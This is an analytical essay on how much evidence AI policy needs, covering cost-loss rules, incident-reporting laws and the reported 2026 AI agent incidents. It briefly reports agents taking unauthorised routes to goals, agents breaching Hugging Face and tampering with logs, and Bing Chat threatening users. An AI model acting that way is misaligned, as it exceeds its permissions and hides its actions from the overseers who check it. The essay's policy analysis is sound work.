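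Challenger shows how the mistake happens, but it can't show how often, because it is famous for ending in disaster and there is no list of the faults that organisations tolerated for years without harm. Psychology was also only part of the cause, since several engineers read the evidence correctly and their managers overruled or ignored them. Tinsley has since written that organisations fail to learn from near misses partly because of poor leadership.

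AI companies could make the same mistake with the agent incidents of 2026, most of which did no known harm. The limited damage may have been luck. Applying Feynman's argument means asking whether the developers understand why the agents acted as they did, and therefore what would limit them next time. Anthropic ran simulations to find out, and they showed that the company's first explanation was wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training, so they did not treat the incidents simply as successes. A company would be repeating the shuttle programme's mistake more clearly if it accepted more unauthorised behaviour each time such behaviour proved harmless.

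### Whether talk of catastrophe hides present harm

People disagree about whether warnings of a future AI catastrophe make the public care less about harm that is already happening. In 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge of distraction into steps. One version requires first that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and second that these distract from present harms. The paper finds a simpler explanation for the first step, which is that ChatGPT's success attracted the money and also made people worry about extinction.

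Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how news about AI affects people's judgments of its impact. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read five news items about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms (such as bias and misinformation) or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

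People who read news items about catastrophe rated AI's ability to cause one about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same items changed their ratings of AI's present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Significant after correcting for the number of tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | Yes |
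| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | No |

Only the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment supports the claim that warnings about existential risk distract people from present harms, and that fall did not recur in the larger third experiment. The third experiment's result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points out of ten. In every group, people also considered present harms more likely than existential ones. Together, these results are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people dismiss the harm AI does now.

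However, participants could rate every danger highly, since rating one highly did not limit how they rated the others, whereas a parliament has limited time and a foundation cannot spend the same money on both extinction research and bias research. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of related research, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured opinions straight after a single reading, so they cannot show what years of such coverage would do.

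The reverse effect could matter as much. If news about deepfakes and biased software made AI's dangers seem familiar and manageable, people might worry less about an unprecedented catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about present harms. They chart its ratings of existential risks beside the control group's but do not discuss whether the reading lowered those ratings. Their data are public, so other researchers could test this.

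Present harms may get more public attention than the prospect of catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Most of them work for campaign groups and think tanks that want the public to take more interest in AI, so they have a reason to look for messages that work. How strongly people respond to a danger also doesn't show how great it is. A campaign that chose its message for its effect could leave people worried about AI in general but no better informed about the catastrophe the campaigners had in mind.

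## How much evidence should be needed before acting

Governments and companies often have to decide on precautions before anyone knows how dangerous an AI system is. How strong the evidence should be depends on how burdensome the precaution is, how much harm it would prevent, whether a mistake could be reversed, and what people would learn by waiting. People who argue over "evidence-based" AI policy often disagree about these four things but rarely quantify them.

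### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, describes an *evidence dilemma* for governments. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious dangers.

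The review is an example of the delay. It appeared in February 2026, covered research published before December 2025, and said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour. The figure was three hours by April, according to the forecasting record that Todd compiled.

Some evidence cannot exist until people use a system. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models retrained to sound warmer. These models made errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals, yet scored about as well on standard tests. Only developers have certain other evidence, including what data they used and what went wrong in training.

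The British scholar David Collingridge described an older form of the dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young and easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that young technologies keep changing and that their effects appear only after people have built them into products and daily life.

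*Collingridge's dilemma* highlights that technologies become harder to control as they spread. A developer can withhold an AI model before release, but nobody can recall it once thousands of people have downloaded it. Collingridge's answer was to keep decisions correctable, for example by keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. AI has developed in nearly the opposite way, with a few models supporting products in medicine, finance and education.

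### Weighing a precaution against a loss

Weather forecasters use a rule for deciding when to act on a risk. *Predictability and economic value* traces it to 1922. A road manager who expects ice can pay a cost *C* to treat the road, or do nothing and suffer a loss *L* if ice forms. Over many nights, the cheapest policy is to treat the road whenever the probability of ice is above *C*/*L*. If treatment prevents only part of the damage, *L* is the part it prevents.

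Suppose a $10 million precaution would halve a $2 billion loss. It would save $1 billion if the loss occurred, so it is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 1% ($10 million divided by $1 billion).

| Chance of the harm | Average cost without the precaution | Average cost with it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $4 million | $12 million | Do nothing |
| 1% | $20 million | $20 million | Either |
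| 5% | $100 million | $60 million | Take the precaution |

An official who would act only if 95% confident of harm would refuse to spend $10 million on a precaution even when the chance of harm was 90% and the precaution would save $900 million on average.

The cost of a precaution has to include whatever people give up because of it. If the precaution also delayed a useful product and lost $90 million in benefits, its full cost would be $100 million and the threshold would rise to 10%. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous a model is and still disagree about restricting it, because one expects much more benefit from it.

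### Harm that nobody can undo

Suppose a flaw in a model would cause $50 million of damage a year. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer might fix the flaw after a year. A $10 million precaution that prevented the flaw would then be worth taking if the chance of the flaw were above 20%. If people can download the model, the damage could continue for 20 years and reach $1 billion, which lowers the threshold to 1% (ignoring that people usually give distant losses less weight).

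Averages are useful to a city that treats its roads many times, because it can make up for one unlucky night. They are less useful when a loss is final, as human extinction would be. That finality is a reason to take some precautions even a little below the threshold, much as households buy insurance that costs more than the damage they expect.

For extinction, however, the rule can justify expensive precautions even when the probability is very low. If each of 8 billion lives counts as $10 million, a $10 billion precaution that cut the risk by a tenth would be worthwhile if the probability of extinction were about 1 in 800,000. The argument then depends on whether the precaution would work. A pause in one country might reduce the risk, or increase it by letting less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. If it were equally likely to cut the risk by a tenth or raise it by a tenth, its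 expected benefit would be zero, however bad the harm.

### When the probability is itself uncertain

Nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe, and experts' estimates vary widely. For a single decision under the cost-loss rule, only the average of the plausible estimates matters. Suppose nine of ten equally credible advisers put the chance of the $2 billion loss at 0.1%, and the tenth puts it at 20%. The average is about 2.1%, so the $10 million precaution is worth taking, although nine of the ten would advise against it.

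The tenth adviser's estimate decides the matter if the official gives it a weight above 4.5%. Had the adviser said 40%, a weight of about 2.3% would have been enough. Advisers can therefore gain influence by exaggerating, so an official needs to ask what supports each figure before deciding how much weight to give it. But ignoring a danger because its probability is unknown isn't neutral either, since that amounts to setting the probability at zero.

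### When waiting would bring better information

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a hazard is real. If it is, the $2 billion loss has a 10% chance of happening, so the overall chance of the loss is 2%. A year-long study would show for certain whether the hazard is real. The government can pay for the same $10 million precaution now, or it can pay $3 million to have the precaution in place during the study and the other $7 million only if the study confirms the hazard. The table compares each choice with doing nothing, leaving out the cost of the study.

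| Choice | Average gain if none of the danger falls during the study | If a quarter does | If half does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the full precaution now | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Wait, then act if the hazard is real | $18 million | $13 million | $8 million |
| Take it temporarily, then continue if the hazard is real | $15.6 million | $15.6 million | $15.6 million |
| Wait, but the precaution then costs $50 million | $10 million | $5 million | $0 |

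Waiting is the best choice only if less than 12% of the danger falls during the study. Otherwise the temporary precaution is better, which supports Collingridge's preference for decisions that people can correct. The last row shows the dilemma he described. If the precaution becomes five times as expensive during the study, waiting is no better than acting now, even if no harm can occur in that time.

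Study results are rarely clear-cut. Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, could not settle whether AI helped novices. Waiting alone doesn't resolve the uncertainty either, because a few years without an incident are weak evidence about a rare harm. Anyone who recommends waiting should be able to say who will collect the evidence and what result would be enough to justify acting.

### The call for evidence-based policy

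In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to write and follow safety plans. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his demand for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". It also quotes members of Congress who opposed the bill because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote in 2024 that governments should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policy.

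Bommasani and a larger group have since proposed that governments produce that evidence by encouraging testing before release, making large developers disclose more about their safety practices, tracking harms after release, and protecting independent researchers who test models in good faith. At present, a researcher who tries to get round a chatbot's safeguards may lose their account or face legal action. The group also accepts that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for evidence to delay action. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) again ask for evidence on AI's progress and effects. They also want society to become better at withstanding harm, which they call the most neglected defence.

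The cost-loss rule supports part of this position. A highly committal policy has a large *C*, so it should need a higher probability of harm. If a restriction costs $900 million and averts a $1 billion loss, the threshold is 90%. But that threshold would be far too strict for the $10 million precaution, so no single threshold can suit every policy.

People who demand more evidence also need to specify what evidence would be enough. Casper and colleagues complain that the 2024 article set goals too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had met them. One goal was a classification of risks, though a large one already existed. A more specific approach is the *if-then commitment*, in which a developer or government decides in advance what it will do if a model shows a certain ability. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, gives the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser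 on biological weapons. The developer might have to show that even a determined user could not get such advice, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the model.

People who disagree about how likely this ability is can still agree on how to respond to it, but they must also agree on how to test for it. The models of 2025 would have triggered a commitment tied to the written virology test, but not one tied to a large gain in Active Site's laboratory trial.

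### Waiting for harm or acting on argument alone

Transformer points out that, ideally, nobody will ever have evidence of an AI catastrophe, because none will happen. Requiring observed harm before acting means accepting all the harm from the first case. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the first case might injure one person and lead to a fix that protects thousands. But if a harm can happen only once, there are no later cases to prevent, so waiting to observe it means never acting to prevent it.

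Most supporters of evidence-based policy do not insist on waiting for harm before acting. Even Newsom said governments cannot wait for a major catastrophe. Experiments, near misses and knowledge of how a system works can provide evidence before harm occurs, as the chemistry of CFCs did before anyone found the ozone hole.

Acting on argument alone leads to the opposite mistake. People can think up dangers much faster than they can test them. Suppose campaigners describe 1,000 plausible but untested dangers, and only one would happen, causing $1 billion in damage. Spending $10 million to prevent each one would cost $10 billion. Some of the precautions could also create new dangers, and the false alarms would make people less likely to believe the one true warning.

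An argument deserves more weight once it has led to a prediction that could have failed but came true. The incidents of 2026 made the theory that AI agents would take useful but unauthorised routes to their goals more credible, but they are much weaker evidence for a later step such as human extinction.

### What AI adds to existing dangers

Supporters of evidence-based policy often ask about *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds to what existing technology already allows. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants to keep to existing rules until people understand the marginal risks of AI compared with other computer systems. The comparison keeps people from exaggerating AI's risks by blaming a chatbot for instructions that anyone could already find in a library. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies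 it to downloadable models, which add little risk if they only repeat what cheap tools can do, but finds that most evaluations still don't make the comparison systematically.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends judging existing dangers that AI could worsen, such as cyberattacks, by how much risk AI adds. It recommends measuring that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) likewise proposes setting limits for misuse by estimating the harm expected without AI and then the extra harm that AI would enable.

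Whether a new model's added risk is acceptable can depend on the baseline used to measure it. If a developer compares each model with the last one and accepts any increase in risk below 10%, twenty releases that each raise risk by 5% will all pass, even though the final risk is about 2.7 times the original. If the developer compared every release with the original risk instead, the second would already fail. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" problem and finds that developers use inconsistent baselines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that comparing new models with existing ones could allow total risk to grow exponentially.

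According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety framework allows the company, when deciding whether to release a model, to consider how much risk it adds beyond competitors' models. That can be reasonable for one company, because withholding a model does little good if attackers can use an equally dangerous one. But if two companies each assume that the other will release, both can conclude that their own model adds no risk, even though the danger would not exist if neither released. A government that can restrain both companies should compare what would happen if both released their models with what would happen if neither did.

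Marginal risk is little help in judging a danger that would not exist without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios in which people lose control of AI have no baseline. The marginal risk is then the whole risk, and past rates cannot show how large it is.

### The case that the evidence is biased

Casper and colleagues object that a government that relies on existing evidence will overlook some problems systematically. Their reasons include:

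- *Selective disclosure.* In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
- *Ease of measurement.* Researchers can readily count openly prejudiced statements by a chatbot, and developers can train it not to make them. The same chatbot may still associate certain groups with worse jobs or traits, which is harder to detect.
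- *Precedent.* A long run of success can hide a danger that has not yet caused harm, as happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

Casper and colleagues add that AI companies fund or employ many of the researchers who study AI. The 2024 article had 17 authors, five of whom had company ties that it did not disclose, though Bommasani's larger group later listed such ties. Casper and colleagues also place a recent letter on AI beside old statements about tobacco and climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which.

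The similarity is striking, but neither it nor the company ties prove anyone wrong, as the case of saccharin showed.

The three biases are real, but other biases can make a danger look larger than it is. News coverage favours dramatic failures, and a company may gain from publishing alarming tests that make its model look powerful. When nobody knows the size of a bias, it is usually best to widen the range of estimates in both directions. The objection therefore supports improving the evidence more than it supports assuming that AI is more dangerous than it looks.

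### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive rules*, which limit what developers may build or release, from *process rules*, which govern how developers work and what they document. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance may justify delaying a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

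They list 15 goals for such rules. Developers would have to register advanced models, assess their risks, let outsiders assess them too, and report serious incidents. Governments would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals in February 2025, and Britain and the United States had fully adopted one each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by researchers from many countries, similarly asks governments to set up reporting that would produce evidence on shared risks.

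Under the cost-loss rule, requiring companies to report can be worthwhile before anyone has proved a danger. In the example of the year-long study, knowing whether the hazard was real raised the average gain from $10 million to as much as $18 million. A reporting rule that provided the same knowledge for $2 million would be a good investment, even with an 80% chance that the hazard was not real.

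Companies are unlikely to supply all of this evidence voluntarily. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns firms against writing down dangers, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. If every developer has to keep such records, a careful one is no longer at a disadvantage for keeping them.

Governments also have to decide which developers the rules cover. Many proposals base this on the amount of computing power used to train a model. Former President Biden's order on AI, for example, required developers to report certain safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no agreement among researchers on whether such thresholds are a good guide to risk. They may also become less reliable, because developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers.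 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds imperfect but necessary and recommends revising them as AI changes. A poor threshold matters much less for a process rule, where wrongly covering a harmless model only creates extra paperwork, than for a substantive rule, where it could keep a useful product off the market.

### Burden, overreach and delay

Critics say that 15 sets of requirements would overburden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that paperwork burdens developers far less than a ban would, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do some of the most demanding work, such as risk assessments. This is a good answer for large companies, but not for a small one that has made no such plans and employs no lawyers. The existing promises also reduce the expected benefit of the requirements, because a rule adds less information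 if companies already collect it. The main gain would then be that outsiders could see the results, compare them and hold companies to their promises.

Another objection is that reporting leads to overreach because officials use what they learn to justify restrictions. Casper and colleagues reply that people would still have to decide on any later restriction, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This reply is persuasive, but it assumes that officials will interpret the information well. A minister who mistook a count of control incidents for a count of injuries, for example, could impose a needless ban. Reports should therefore state how serious each event was and how much the systems were used. With that information, the evidence could also lead a government to relax a rule.

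Some people make the opposite complaint, that gathering evidence first is too slow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to start with transparency laws and use what they reveal to write stricter ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* calls this "dangerously naive" given his own forecast that very powerful AI is only one or two years away. An earlier article in Transformer allowed 24 months for legislation alone.

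Under that forecast, much of the danger could arrive before the stricter laws are in place. In the worked example, a temporary precaution then does better than waiting, as long as it works and officials can end it easily. Someone who expects such systems in twenty years has a much stronger case for starting with transparency alone.

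## Turning past incidents into preparation

Collecting reports of past incidents protects people only if somebody acts on them, and the next accident will rarely be a copy of the last one. A chatbot company that responds to a poisoning by blocking the name of one chemical has prepared for that poisoning and little else. Preparing for harms that differ from the record takes six steps:

1. Detect the incident and report it.
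2. Investigate what caused it.
3. Find which safeguards failed and which ones held.
4. Vary the incident by imagining a more capable system, wider use, a hostile user or no lucky interruption.
5. Set a trigger that commits someone to further action.
6. Rehearse the response.

### From one poisoning to a plan

When a man in Seattle poisoned himself by replacing table salt with sodium bromide, detecting AI's role depended on luck. His doctors recognised the rare poisoning, but their only evidence that a chatbot had played a part was what he told them. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, The Future Society's summary of a meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, reports that this is typical and that AI incidents come to light mainly through journalists, social media and lawsuits.

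The second step is to look for the cause. The chatbot gave the doctors the same suggestion, so a one-off error is unlikely. It may have answered a question about chemistry without asking what the salt was for. OpenAI could test this by asking the same question many times, with and without mentioning food.

The chatbot could have stopped the poisoning by asking about the purpose, the man by checking with a pharmacist, and the seller by asking why he wanted the chemical. The hospital was the safeguard that worked, but it became involved only because his symptoms were dramatic. The fourth step is to remove that kind of luck from the scenario and change other conditions one at a time.

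| Change | How the harm could differ | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| More capable system | An AI agent orders the chemical and adds it to a meal plan | A person must approve any purchase of chemicals |
| Wider use | A catering company relies on the same advice for thousands of meals | Release to a few customers first, with a way to trace who received the advice |
| Hostile user | Someone plants false diet advice on web pages that the chatbot reads | Test the chatbot with deliberately misleading pages |
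| No lucky interruption | The substitute does slow damage without obvious symptoms | Ask poison centres to record whether a patient used a chatbot |

None of these precautions is specific to bromide, so they would also help with other substances. People can invent endless variations, so it is sensible to keep only those that lead to a test or precaution somebody could carry out.

For the trigger, the company might decide to stop giving advice on food substitutes if the chatbot recommends a poison in more than 1 in 1,000 test conversations, or if doctors report a second case. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below that limit would take about 3,000 conversations without an error. Choosing the limit beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

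A rehearsal could start with a pretend call from a poison centre on a Friday night. Staff would have to find out who can change the chatbot's answers at the weekend, how long the change takes, and whether they can find and warn other users who received the same advice. The Future Society notes that aviation and nuclear power require such exercises, whereas many organisations using AI have never tested their plans.

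### Which incidents developers must report

Public reporting laws cover the first step for only some developers and some harms.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to health | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Since August 2025 |
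| EU rules for high-risk systems, such as AI for hiring | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach of the law | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving the most advanced models | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

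The EU's first duty comes from Article 55 of its AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Officials gained the power to enforce it in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and developers may comply without following the code. Developers who follow the code must also update their reports every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

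The high-risk rules go further. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires companies to investigate the incident, correct the problem, and tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A quick repair can destroy the evidence. But lawmakers have postponed these rules. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists incident reporting among the delayed duties, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates.

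Under California's *SB 53*, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law focuses on catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California Assembly analysis. *SB 53* exempts the developers' reports from the state's open-records law, but it requires the office to send a report of its own to the legislature and governor.

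In September 2025, New York's bill was stricter than California's law. It required developers to report even a hack that had only the potential to cause serious harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Later amendments brought New York's act closer to California's. Illinois has also passed a law with reporting requirements, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

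If the bromide poisoning had happened in Europe in 2026, OpenAI would probably have had to report it once it knew, because three weeks in hospital counts as serious harm to health. The case would have fallen far short of California's threshold for mandatory reporting.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, adds that the office does not think the law covers every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

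SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, the theft of a model and the loss of control over one, count only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, but the damage at Hugging Face was far below the $1 billion threshold. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, except during a test designed to provoke the deception.

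The officials' conclusion is most open to dispute for the fourth kind. Some of the agents tampered with logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. Still, the state would have had to show that a catastrophe had become more likely. Whichever reading is right, a law meant to reveal early signs of danger did not produce a report on the best-known example so far.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Nobody can test that claim, because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 too, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company changed its position in August.

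In November, experts advising California proposed wider incident reporting and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California, presents these proposals as next steps, but they are not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends SB 53 as a first step meant to gather evidence for later rules. It agrees that the state needs enough information about serious incidents.

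### Seven proposals and the fear of lawsuits

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026 by a research organisation that studies AI policy, recommends seven changes:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
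4. Make it easier to establish which agent did what.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out legal protection, called a *safe harbour*, for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have brought the Hugging Face breach within the rules. The third addresses a weakness in how outsiders investigated it. Pho reports that the researchers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. The investigation therefore left out which safeguard failed, and without knowing that, other developers have little to copy or avoid. European law would not have solved this. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons.

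All seven proposals concern the largest developers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this leaves out much of the danger. A developer cannot see what goes wrong once people download its model and run it themselves, so Matias and Zhang want reports from everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that use the model. They also object to using training compute to decide which models to cover, because an agent's danger depends on how freely it can act and what tools it has.

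Candid reports can be expensive for the company. Suppose a developer discovers a near miss, and officials have a 10% chance of learning about it if the developer doesn't report it. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, so the expected penalty for silence is at most $100,000. If reporting would cost more than that in lawsuits and lost business, a company that cared only about money would stay silent. Companies do care about other things, and OpenAI published details of the Hugging Face breach though California law didn't require it to. But Hugging Face could have revealed that attack anyway, while a near miss inside a company has no outside witness who could report it.

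A safe harbour would reduce the legal risk of reporting incidents. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. The protection has to be narrow, because otherwise a developer could report a harm to avoid paying for it. American aviation offers a model. Pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and their regulator may waive the penalty for an unintentional violation, but not for a crime or an accident. For AI, a court could refuse to accept the report itself as evidence while still letting victims sue over the harm and obtain the underlying records.

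The EU has taken a smaller step by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. This is unlikely to reassure companies much, since an opposing lawyer could still use the report to work out where to look. The Future Society's experts found no single solution because they think severe penalties discourage disclosure, compulsory reports can become empty paperwork, and voluntary schemes miss serious harms. They favour compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses, while GovAI would make both compulsory. GovAI's approach seems better for near misses like the Hugging Face agents' earlier activity, which only the developer could have seen, if the rule is limited to a short list of defined events. Otherwise, officials could receive tens of thousands of trivial reports.

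### Matching old incidents to new products

Even a complete incident database is of little use to a small company that can't tell which cases apply to its product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool meant to find those cases, using data on 2,034 public incidents and 10,443 AI products. The tool uses GPT-4o, a language model, to describe each product and incident by eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the kind of user. It then scores every incident by the features it shares with the company's product and by how similar the two descriptions are. The company sees the five best matches, along with imagined scenarios and suggested precautions.

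One test product was Fryda, a digital wallet that stores receipts. RiskLens recommended a case in which users of Character.AI could see other people's private conversations. Both the wallet and the entertainment chatbot hold information that users expect to stay private, though they have little else in common. A simpler program that compared only the wording of the descriptions picked a dispute about the images used to train an art generator.

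Tang and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 products. In blind comparisons of the methods' suggestions, GPT-4o preferred RiskLens in 212 of 246 cases (86%). On products from the following 20 months, RiskLens won 128 of 150 comparisons (85%). The second result is encouraging because the products had changed a great deal, with autonomous agents growing from 1% of them to 18%.

The main weakness is that GPT-4o also supplied the 50,000 relevance ratings used to train RiskLens. The tool may therefore have learned to make suggestions that GPT-4o rates highly, which may not be the ones that prevent accidents. A human check of 50 comparisons agreed with GPT-4o in 86% of them, but one of the tool's own authors made the judgements and another verified them. A comparison also shows only which of two suggestions was better, and both could be useless.

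In a separate study, 21 people familiar with AI each drafted a plan for assessing a product's risks, then revised it after using RiskLens. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that there was no comparison group, so a second attempt might have improved the plans without the tool. Participants also suggested criteria that the tool lacked, such as whether children might use the product and which safeguards it already had. After Tang and colleagues added 13 such features, the share of comparisons RiskLens won rose from 86% to 91%, but the judge's instructions had also changed to reflect the suggestions, so the rise is hard to interpret.

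A more convincing test would give RiskLens only the incidents up to some date, then check whether its suggestions resembled what later went wrong with each product. Even a tool that passed could only rank kinds of harm that have already happened.

### Insuring losses that have hardly happened

Insurers face the same shortage of cases but still have to set prices. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists pricing insurance among the uses of incident data. When an insurer has few claims of its own, it usually combines them with data from a similar business, giving its own record more weight as that record grows.

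Suppose an insurer covers 200 companies against errors by their chatbots, and two make a claim in the first year, a claim rate of 1%. The rate for comparable insurance on human advisers is 3%. If the insurer gives its own short record a weight of 20%, its estimate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 3%, or 2.6%. With an average claim of $500,000, the expected loss is $13,000 per customer. Adding $5,000 for expenses, profit and uncertainty makes the premium $18,000.

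This calculation works only if the claims are mostly independent. Human advisers make different mistakes on different days, but all 200 companies may use the same AI model. If one faulty update led to a claim from every customer, the insurer would owe $100 million, equal to almost 28 years of premiums. The insurer cannot estimate the chance of such an event from two unconnected claims. Insurers therefore limit their possible losses, for example by capping the total payout for a single faulty model, sharing the loss with other insurers or excluding AI altogether. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

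An insurer's decision to exclude AI losses or charge a high price to cover them is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. The insurer may just be unable to tell how many customers would claim at once. A low price can mislead too, because the policy's cap leaves the worst losses to somebody else. Insurers' conditions may be more useful than their prices. An insurer that requires customers to keep logs and test their backups encourages precautions that work even if its estimate of the risk is wrong.

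### Precautions that help against many dangers

Some precautions, such as banning a type of model or building a costly defence against one kind of attack, make sense only if people have a fairly good estimate of a particular risk. Backups, trained response teams and monitoring depend less on such an estimate, because they help with many kinds of failure, including some that nobody has thought of.

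Suppose a backup system costs $2 million a year and would save $30 million in each of ten different emergencies, each with a 1% yearly chance. It would save an average of $3 million a year. If three of the ten dangers turned out to be imaginary, it would still save $2.1 million, more than it costs. A defence against only one of the ten, costing $200,000 a year, would save an average of $300,000 a year if the 1% estimate is right, but would lose money if the true chance is 0.5%. The broad precaution has less of an advantage if the same mistake affects every estimate. If all ten chances were really 0.5%, the backup would save only $1.5 million a year and would also lose money.

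Broad precautions like these add to society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want more of it. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, hospitals, banks and governments should have some time to strengthen their defences, and would not first have to work out how powerful AI will become. Much of the work would also help with ordinary accidents. A hospital that can run on paper for a week is better prepared for a cyberattack, a faulty update or a power cut.

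The objection is that some harms are irreversible. Backups can restore a hospital's files, but they can't bring back patients who died, and nobody would be left to recover from human extinction. Some of the experts at The Future Society's meeting also argued that certain harms cannot be undone and may spread too quickly for a response. Others replied that rules against harms that have not happened are burdensome and speculative.

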